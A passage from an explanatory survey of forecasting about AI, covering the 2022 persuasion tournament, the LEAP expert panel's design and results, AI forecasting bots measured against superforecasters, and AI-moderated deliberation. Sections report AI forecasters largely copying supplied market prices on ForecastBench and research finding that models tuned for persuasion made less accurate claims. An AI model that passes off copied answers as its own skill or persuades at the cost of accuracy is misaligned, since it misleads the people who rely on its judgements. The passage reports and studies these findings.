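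This is a serious objection to estimates as high as 25%, though it would be stronger if the superforecasters had shown that they could judge unprecedented events decades ahead. It doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, because someone who distrusts all theories about advanced AI should also distrust the theory that it will resemble earlier technologies.

### Evidence, loyalty or an unanswerable question

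Two people who met the conditions of Aumann's theorem would have agreed by the end of the eight weeks. The participants still disagreed, so they evidently had different prior beliefs or did not trust each other's reasoning, and there is evidence for both.

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from finding that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Most sceptics would not change their estimates at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. One sceptic explained that those researchers had already failed to convince them, so the researchers changing their minds would matter only if they had good reasons.

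This could be group loyalty, since it is embarrassing to disagree with colleagues about a belief they all share. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers as a source of information. The organisers had chosen the groups for their opposing views and partly through different professional networks, so both explanations would produce the same division, and the forecasts cannot distinguish them.

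A difference in worldview fits the participants' own explanations best, though "worldview" is partly a label for whatever the other hypotheses leave unexplained. One reader proposed testing whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only about AI, they may be defending a conclusion they already hold. Researchers could also check whether people who trust such arguments forecast less accurately in general.

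The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their records on shorter-term questions gave outsiders no clear reason to favour either side.

The most plausible explanation is that the discussion supplied many arguments but little new evidence about the premises that divided the participants. They could explain why they compared AI to a new species or a new machine, but they had no agreed way to test these comparisons. More hours of the same discussion would probably not have helped much. The concerned participants who cited the public reaction to GPT-4 had changed their forecasts because of an event that both sides could see.

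The remaining disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. One participant thought the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. That is reasonable for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It is much less convincing for halting AI development for decades, a far greater sacrifice that might be justified at 25% but not at 1%.

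## Expert panels and survey design, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same group of people about AI roughly once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* how they designed the panel, LEAP, to correct faults in earlier surveys of AI researchers. Participants answer alone, as in those surveys, but LEAP also has fixed resolution rules and prizes for accuracy, like a forecasting tournament.

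### How LEAP works

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys. They explain their answers in writing and can win prizes for good explanations.

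| Fault of earlier surveys | LEAP's remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most reached only authors at AI conferences | Several kinds of expert, with weights to correct for who answers | Most of the people on the institute's lists did not take part |
| Each recorded opinion at one moment | The same people answer every month, and some questions return each year | People drop out; 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first |
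| Vague questions | Resolution rules that panellists see before they answer | Some questions still confuse people |
| Nobody can check distant forecasts in time | A mixture of near and distant questions | Accuracy about 2027 may not carry over to 2050 |
| People answered quickly and earned nothing for accuracy | More time, background data and accuracy prizes | Everyone sees the same data, which can give them the same errors |

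About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, around half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Weighting corrects for some of the differences between those who answered and those who did not. For example, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Correcting for this alone would count each of them about half as much (14/28) and everyone else about 1.2 times as much (86/72). Murphy and colleagues also adjusted for age, employer and several other traits, and the results hardly changed.

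Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Only 8% of the respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of the people invited, so the answers from laboratory staff count about double. If these respondents are not typical of their colleagues, the weighting also doubles the resulting error. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information. That may be proper, but it means the panel loses some of the local knowledge that Hayek valued.

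### Uncertainty and disagreement

A median can hide how unsure the experts are. For many questions, LEAP panellists therefore give three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The organisers fit a curve to each person's values and average the curves into a "pooled distribution". Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

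Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. The average of their variances is (25 + 225)/2, or 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, which adds 10², or 100. The total variance is 225, which gives a standard deviation of 15 points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 56% of the total variance.

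The real panel's results were similar. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7% to 35%. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest. Across all questions of this kind, the two contributed almost equally.

Murphy and colleagues warn that pooling may not produce the most accurate forecast, even if every expert is well calibrated. In that case, the pooled range tends to be too wide, for the same reason that the Good Judgment Project moved its averages closer to 0% or 100%. The ends of the distribution also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, as they did in the AI Impacts surveys.

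### Why panellists don't talk to each other

LEAP has no teams or deliberation. Murphy and colleagues give as their reason that debate in the 2022 tournament did not generally resolve disagreements. They seem to draw too broad a lesson from that tournament. Its most persistent disagreement was about extinction by 2100, while many of LEAP's questions resolve by 2030 and are more like the questions on which teams helped in the Good Judgment Project.

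Discussion can also reveal that people have misunderstood a question. The institute had to discard one about the use of AI in schools because panellists interpreted it in opposite ways. A short conversation would probably have exposed the problem before anyone gave a final answer. The institute could test whether discussion helps by randomly assigning some panellists to small, separate discussion groups and comparing their accuracy with everyone else's.

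Panellists get a very slow version of Delphi's feedback. The institute publishes each wave's forecasts with a summary of the panellists' reasons, and it asks some of the questions again about a year later. Panellists who change their answers may therefore have learned something new about AI or have read what the others said.

### A vote share reported as a probability

One question in the first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. AI would be a capable assistant under "slow progress", an effective collaborator under "moderate progress", and at least as good as the best humans in most fields under "rapid progress". No statistic could show which scenario fitted best, so the panel's own choice in 2030 would settle the question.

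Settling a question by a panel's later opinion is a form of intersubjective resolution, although Murphy and colleagues reserve the term for scoring methods such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for matching other forecasters. Using a panel's opinion makes a vague question answerable, but organisers must be careful about what they ask people to predict. In this case, panellists forecast the percentage of the panel that would choose each scenario. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, and in November 2025 the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

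Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that these are different things. Suppose two panellists, Nina and Omar, both answer 25%.

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| What they expect in 2030 | A 25% chance of a breakthrough that the whole panel calls rapid, and otherwise nothing that anyone calls rapid | Middling progress, which a quarter of the panel is certain to call rapid |
| Average share choosing "rapid" | 25% | 25% |
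| Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" | 25% | 0% |

Nina might also wonder what to write, because she is sure the share will not be 25%. Her best answer is still 25% if the organisers penalise the square of the error, but 0% if they penalise the size of the error.

More generally, let p be a panellist's probability of rapid progress. They expect a fraction a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a fraction b to choose it if it does not. The share they should expect is

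pa + (1 − p)b.

This equals p for every value of p only if a is 100% and b is 0%, meaning everyone in 2030 agrees about what has happened. If a is 80% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% implies a probability of about 19%. If a is 60% and b is 0%, the same answer implies 38%.

One of the paper's authors at first defended the figures as probabilities, as long as the text said "best matching". The blogger titotal raised the issue with the Forecasting Research Institute, and by early December the institute had changed the paper to report that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel.

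The expectation that everyone will agree in 2030 looks especially doubtful for these scenarios. Even "slow progress" included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. One critic thought this scenario was already close to AGI, while some panellists thought it had already happened. Since people disagree this much about current AI, they will probably still disagree in 2030.

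### AGI by majority vote

The AGI question in Wave 8, from April and May 2026, also depends on the panel's later opinion but avoids the earlier mistake. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This is a yes-or-no event, so Nina and Omar could no longer give the same answer for different reasons.

The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are therefore forecasts of when a majority will recognise AGI, assuming this happens before 2100. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. The institute has planned only a few years of surveys, so the panel may no longer exist by then.

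The experts' date is surprisingly late compared with the 2023 AI Impacts survey. LEAP's AGI does not have to do any physical work, yet the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. The difference may come from LEAP's definition, which requires AI to outperform leading professionals in every non-physical occupation. AI Impacts also got much later dates when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. The question format does not explain the difference, because LEAP panellists named years for fixed probabilities, which produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

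Wave 8 also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on the scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
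| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same people answered both times, so a change in membership cannot explain this shift, although it could explain shifts in some of RAND's forecasts in 1964. The shift was modest: about three-quarters of the people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups may have responded to the same advances in AI. The institute had also published the experts' answers in November, so the superforecasters could have read them and moved towards them. LEAP can't separate these explanations unless it hides earlier results from some panellists.

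### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In the next two waves, panellists made separate forecasts for worlds where AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. Wave 9 (May and June 2026) covered harms, and Wave 10 (June and July) covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the Wave 10 results. The table shows the median expert's forecasts from both waves.

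| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

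Experts expected rapid AI progress to make the world healthier and more dangerous, but not to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress.

The differences between the columns may have causes other than faster progress. A world that gets rapid progress by 2030 may also have weaker regulation or richer technology companies, either of which could change the outcomes by itself. Prices in conditional prediction markets have the same limitation.

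Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

### Percentages and odds

The very small probabilities deserve much less trust, because they can change enormously depending on the format in which people answer. In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Others saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

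The second version changed both the format and the information, so it is unclear which mattered more. Either could have a large effect. On a percentage scale, 1% and 5% seem small, and few people think of writing 0.0001%. The "1 in X" format encourages large round numbers, and a list of rare events suggests that the event in question is similarly rare.

Neither median is a good measure of what the public believes, and the lower one is hard to defend as a forecast. If the risk stayed at 1 in 15 million every 75 years, humanity could expect to last about a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and that figure doesn't include the added risks from nuclear weapons or AI.

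Experts are more used to small probabilities and may be harder to sway, but they still have to choose between figures such as 0.08% and 0.8% with little to guide them. LEAP's prizes don't help much, because they are based on the Brier score, which barely distinguishes between such figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the overall probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures, too, may depend on the format in which experts were asked to answer. Asking half of the panel for odds would test this. If the two halves differed by a factor of ten, readers would know not to base policy on the exact number. Comparisons within one format are more reliable, such as the finding that experts consider rapid progress several times as dangerous as slow progress.

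### Progress or its effects

Forecasts of AI's economic effects combine judgements about how capable AI will become and what AI that capable would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and three universities, reports a survey designed to separate these judgements. Economists, AI industry professionals, AI policy professionals, superforecasters and members of the public forecast how fast AI would progress. They also forecast outcomes such as economic growth, employment and inequality under different scenarios for that progress.

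The researchers could then split the disagreement into a part due to views on AI progress and a part due to views on its effects. An invented example with two people shows how.

| | Economist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 20% | 40% |
| Yearly growth if progress is rapid | 3% | 8% |
| Yearly growth otherwise | 2% | 2% |
| Overall forecast of growth | 2.2% | 4.4% |

Their forecasts are 2.2 percentage points apart. If the economist accepted the engineer's view of AI progress, the economist's forecast would rise by 0.2 points, to 2.4%. Also accepting the engineer's view of AI's economic effects would add the other 2.0 points. If the economist instead accepted the engineer's view of the effects first, that would add 1.0 point, and then accepting the view of progress would add 1.2. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.7 points to progress and 1.5 to effects, so about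 two-thirds of the disagreement is about economic effects.

New AI models will gradually settle disputes about AI progress, but they will do little to resolve the disagreement between the economist and the engineer, who could see the same model released and still expect very different growth. LEAP's Wave 10 suggests that AI's effects are hard to foresee even if its pace is given. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, but also gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

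Separate forecasts also let an organiser get each judgement from the people best qualified to make it. Combining the engineer's probability of rapid progress with the economist's view of its effects gives a growth forecast of 2.4%. This works only if both are considering the same scenario, and the argument over "slow progress" shows that people can interpret the same description very differently.

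### Whose forecasts to ask for

Murphy and colleagues found few differences between professions in experts' forecasts of AI progress. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on every forecast that clearly indicated faster or slower progress. Only 8% of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, the results gave little support to the popular idea that economists are more sceptical about AI progress than AI companies' staff.

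In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". LEAP's experts expected much slower progress. Murphy and colleagues present the panel as free from the financial incentives that may colour such statements, although more than a fifth of its experts worked in the industry. Even so, the experts were not more accurate, at least at first. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the previous 18 months AI had progressed faster than AI experts predicted and only slightly slower than company leaders predicted.

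The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of 68 forecasts, and more progress in 21%. For example, the median member of the public thought that driverless cars would provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert thought 20% and superforecasters thought 8%. On most questions, though, the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

Murphy and colleagues tested whether the public gave lower forecasts because many people had answered carelessly or knew little about forecasting. They compared the forecasts of 832 people whose accuracy they knew from 24 earlier questions on other subjects. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the less accurate half in 28% of the forecasts and more in 22%, so poor forecasting skill does not seem to explain the public's lower forecasts.

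Experts and superforecasters were also more optimistic than the public about AI's effects. In Wave 8, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts may know more about what AI will be able to do, but whether its effect is positive also depends on what people value and who gains. A government therefore can't learn how the public will judge the results by surveying only experts.

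## AI systems as forecasters and moderators

Panels of people are slow and expensive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a forecasting question in minutes for a few dollars. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether these models can forecast as well as the best human forecasters, and whether they can help groups of people reason together.

### How an AI forecaster works

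A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so on its own it knows nothing about recent events. Developers therefore build a program around the model that lets it look things up. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one from the hedge fund Bridgewater, which works as follows:

1. Ten copies of a model research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to look for next.
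2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten, such as different base rates, and runs new searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, the program uses that. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The last step uses the Good Judgment Project's formula with *a* set to √3 (about 1.73), which raises a 70% forecast to 81%. Language models need this correction because they hedge, for example by giving a 60% chance when the evidence supports 85%.

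The table shows how each step affected accuracy on 498 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of ten runs, without search | 0.1230 |
| One run, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs, with search | 0.1140 |
| The same, with a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 0.1110 |

Before the last step, the program was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters. With that step, it scored better even when Alur and colleagues adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts in the same way, but the difference was too small to show which was more accurate.

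The program did worse on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, where it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A mixture of about one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price scored 0.106, so the program's forecasts contained information that was missing from the market price.

### Leaked answers

Most of these questions had already resolved when the program answered them. Developers like such tests because the results are immediate, but the answers may be in the model's training data. If a model was trained after an election, for example, its training data probably includes the result. Searches can also reveal outcomes. If the question is whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024, a search for "Google stock price analysis" may return a page that somebody updated later.

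Alur and colleagues used another model to check for leaks, and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained one. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every heavily flagged question raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This is reassuring, although the checking model missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter meant to block pages with leaks before they reach the forecasting model.

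Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid the problem. On 64 live markets in August 2025, the Bridgewater program scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 questions are too few to show which was more accurate. Without search, the program scored 0.361, which is worse than it would have scored by always answering 50%.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench also uses questions about the future. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model on a sample of 200 questions. The institute's later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters.

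By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project had found that teamwork and frequent updating were both associated with better forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while its clients usually get at least 16. Many of the questions also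 concern share prices or temperatures, where a computer that can process a lot of data has an obvious advantage.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these criticisms are fair. Because the AI systems answered later questions than the people did, the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On questions taken from prediction markets, it subtracts the market price's squared error. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates adjusted scores of −0.017 for the superforecasters and −0.022 for Cassi's system. The uncertainty in each score is more than three times the gap between the two.

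A reader of one of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcements thought the benchmark was unfair to AI models because it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats most of its members.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices that ForecastBench gives forecasters. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly less accurate than the prices shown, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9.

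The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices does not explain why the AI systems caught up. But the copying makes the benchmark a poor guide to how well AI systems forecast questions that have no market, including most questions about the distant future.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct contest between human forecasters and AI programs, or bots. In its 2026 tournaments, ten professional forecasters with strong records ("Pros") answered some of the same questions as the bots. The Pros could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best scores on other questions, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts.

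If the bot team gives probability b to what happens and the Pros give it p, the bots score 100 ln(b/p). A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts the average score into how far the bots' probability typically fell short of the Pros', treating every question as yes-or-no.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
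|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest figures, published on 1 December. The 0.26-point gap between Pros and bots could very easily be due to chance, but either side could also have a small real advantage. For the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus calculated a margin of error from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

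The best individual forecasters were still human, but only four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a change of mind. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the competing systems.

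These contests address several of Good Judgment's objections, because the people were forecasting at the same time as the bots and could talk to each other. The results do not show whether AI will become much better than people at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The results so far are consistent with that prediction.

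### Trading profits

In July 2026, the founder of one AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%.

Alexander believed both reports of trading profits, but they are poor evidence of the systems' accuracy. People whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it. A trader can also profit by forecasting better than whoever takes the other side of the bet, who may be much less accurate than a superforecaster. A program can search hundreds of markets a week for badly priced contracts, while a person with equally good judgement may have time for only a few. The first founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the system had already made most of the easy profits and similar programs were now competing for the rest.

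### Why more copies add little

An organiser can run a thousand copies of a model for less than it costs to hire a small panel, but this doesn't provide a thousand independent opinions. The expected Brier score of an average of n runs is

S + V/n,

where V is the average variance of a question's forecast from one run to the next, and S is the score that an unlimited number of runs would get. In the Bridgewater test, one run scored 0.1182 and ten scored 0.1140, so V is about 0.0047 and S about 0.1135. Going from ten copies to a million would improve the score by only 0.0005. The remaining error is common to all the copies, and averaging cannot remove it, just as it cannot remove the errors that human experts share.

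Different bots can share errors too. In the summer tournament, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Most of the extra bots were less skilled, but combining so many forecasts should have cancelled most of their errors if those errors were independent. Hedging may partly explain the larger team's lower score, since the median of forecasts that all lean towards 50% will lean that way too.

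### When models consult each other

Deliberation among models seems to help only when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), Schneider and Schramm had groups of three models run a short Delphi exercise on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model made a forecast, read the other two and then revised its own. This reduced logarithmic error by about 4% when the models came from three different companies and worked from the same information, but it did not help groups made up of three copies of one model.

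The Bridgewater supervisor also did better with new information, beating the simple average of the ten forecasts only when it could run its own searches. When it could only read the forecasts and their reasons, it scored 0.1168, worse than the average's 0.1140, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

Models can also make poor use of human forecasts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the median forecast of a human crowd. This made the models' forecasts 17–28% more accurate, but averaging the human and model forecasts worked better.

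### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions while consulting a chatbot. One group's chatbot gave advice based on superforecasters' methods. Another group's chatbot was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

Both groups with newer chatbots were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. One question had an outsized effect on the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good adviser and 29% for the bad one. Surprisingly, even the bad adviser helped. People may have benefited from its information while ignoring some of its advice, or from having a more capable model to talk to.

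An AI assistant that improves every panel member's estimate can make the panel's average worse. Suppose a hundred experts have independent errors with variance σ², and an assistant's error has variance σ²/2. If each expert averages their own estimate with the assistant's, each expert's error variance falls from σ² to 0.375σ². But the error variance of the panel's average rises from 0.01σ² to about 0.13σ², because all the estimates now share the assistant's error.

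Real experts share many errors. If those errors have a correlation of 0.3, the panel's variance falls from 0.307σ² to about 0.20σ² with the assistant's help. This assumes the assistant makes different mistakes from the experts. The benefit disappears if the correlation between its error and the panel's average error exceeds about 0.54, which is quite possible for a model trained on the papers and articles the experts read.

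An organiser can avoid much of this risk by collecting the experts' forecasts first and keeping the AI forecasts separate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something similar, publishing forecasts and reasons from three AI systems alongside expert and Metaculus forecasts.

### The Habermas machine

AI can also moderate a discussion without making a forecast. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain discussed divisive political questions through the system:

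1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects those likely to have the most support.
4. Members criticise the group's preferred statement, and the language model revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Successful statements also took account of the minority's criticisms.

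This makes the system promising for some of the work that Delphi's organisers did, such as summarising arguments. Panellists could vote on whether a summary represented their views, which would reduce the organisers' power to distort those views. The system might also help people who disagree about AI to settle on a definition of AGI. But it would be a bad way to choose a probability, because agreeing on a number may not make it more accurate.

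### Persuasion without information

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Neither skill requires a model to be accurate. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg's team found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

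This could weaken what made feedback useful in Dalkey's experiments, where people who knew more changed their answers less. In the earlier example with a true value of 100, the better-informed half averaged 110 and the other half 150. If a model's persuasive arguments for 150 move the better-informed half halfway there, the group's average rises from 130 to 140, further from the true value, even though the two halves agree more closely.

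An organiser could limit the danger by having the AI supply sources and opposing arguments but not recommend a forecast. Giving the AI to a random half of the panel would show whether it made people more accurate or only changed their minds.

### Forecasting advanced AI

AI forecasters have shown skill on some questions about AI. Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, asked whether OpenAI would file by mid-March to go public. Such questions resolve within months, and a program that reads the news quickly has an advantage. There are no comparable scores for AI forecasts about 2050.

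Agreement between systems is weak evidence that their forecasts are accurate. Alexander asked two systems for the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The answers may be similar only because the systems rely on similar models and sources. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that he rejected the forecasts because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems had already forecast well. He concedes that it looked bad to do this the first time they contradicted a belief he cherished.

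The instructions that developers give these systems can also favour one side of the dispute about AI. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible for a question that closes in three months. But much of the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts is about whether AI will make the world change much faster, so a bot with this instruction starts out closer to the sceptics' view. Organisers who use AI to forecast 2050 should run it with and without the instruction and publish both answers.

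## How forecasts about AI have scored, to December 2026

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI had come due by December 2026. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress on test scores and mathematics, but they sometimes overestimated its effects on work and public opinion, so the common claim that they always underestimate AI is only partly right.

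### Forecasts and outcomes

The first four rows of the table come from the 2022 persuasion tournament, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The other three rows come from LEAP. For the tournament's three benchmarks, the percentages are the chance each group gave to AI scoring as high as it did.

| Question | When people answered | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
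|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | Yes, in July 2025 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2022 | 21.4% chance | 9.3% chance | Reached |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 2022 | 25% chance | 7.2% chance | Reached |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 2022 | 43.5% chance | 20.1% chance | Reached |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% score | – | At least 33% |
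| Longest software task with 80% success, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | At least 3.1 hours, by 8 May |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | 60% chance | – | Yes, in November 2026 |

On average, superforecasters gave the four tournament outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust the experts more about AI. The four outcomes were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. If we treat them as a single event, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they had been independent, we would multiply the four ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

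### The olympiads

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the mathematical olympiad's six problems. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The institute counted gold-level performance as a win, though a very strict judge might have ruled that no AI had won a medal because the models were not official contestants.

The experts' 8.6% was close to the figure Paul Christiano gave in the bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both forecasts were old by the time of the contest. As Rose Hadshar points out, tournament participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who kept updating did much better. By March 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. (The July results did not settle that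 question at once, because the public could not yet use the models.)

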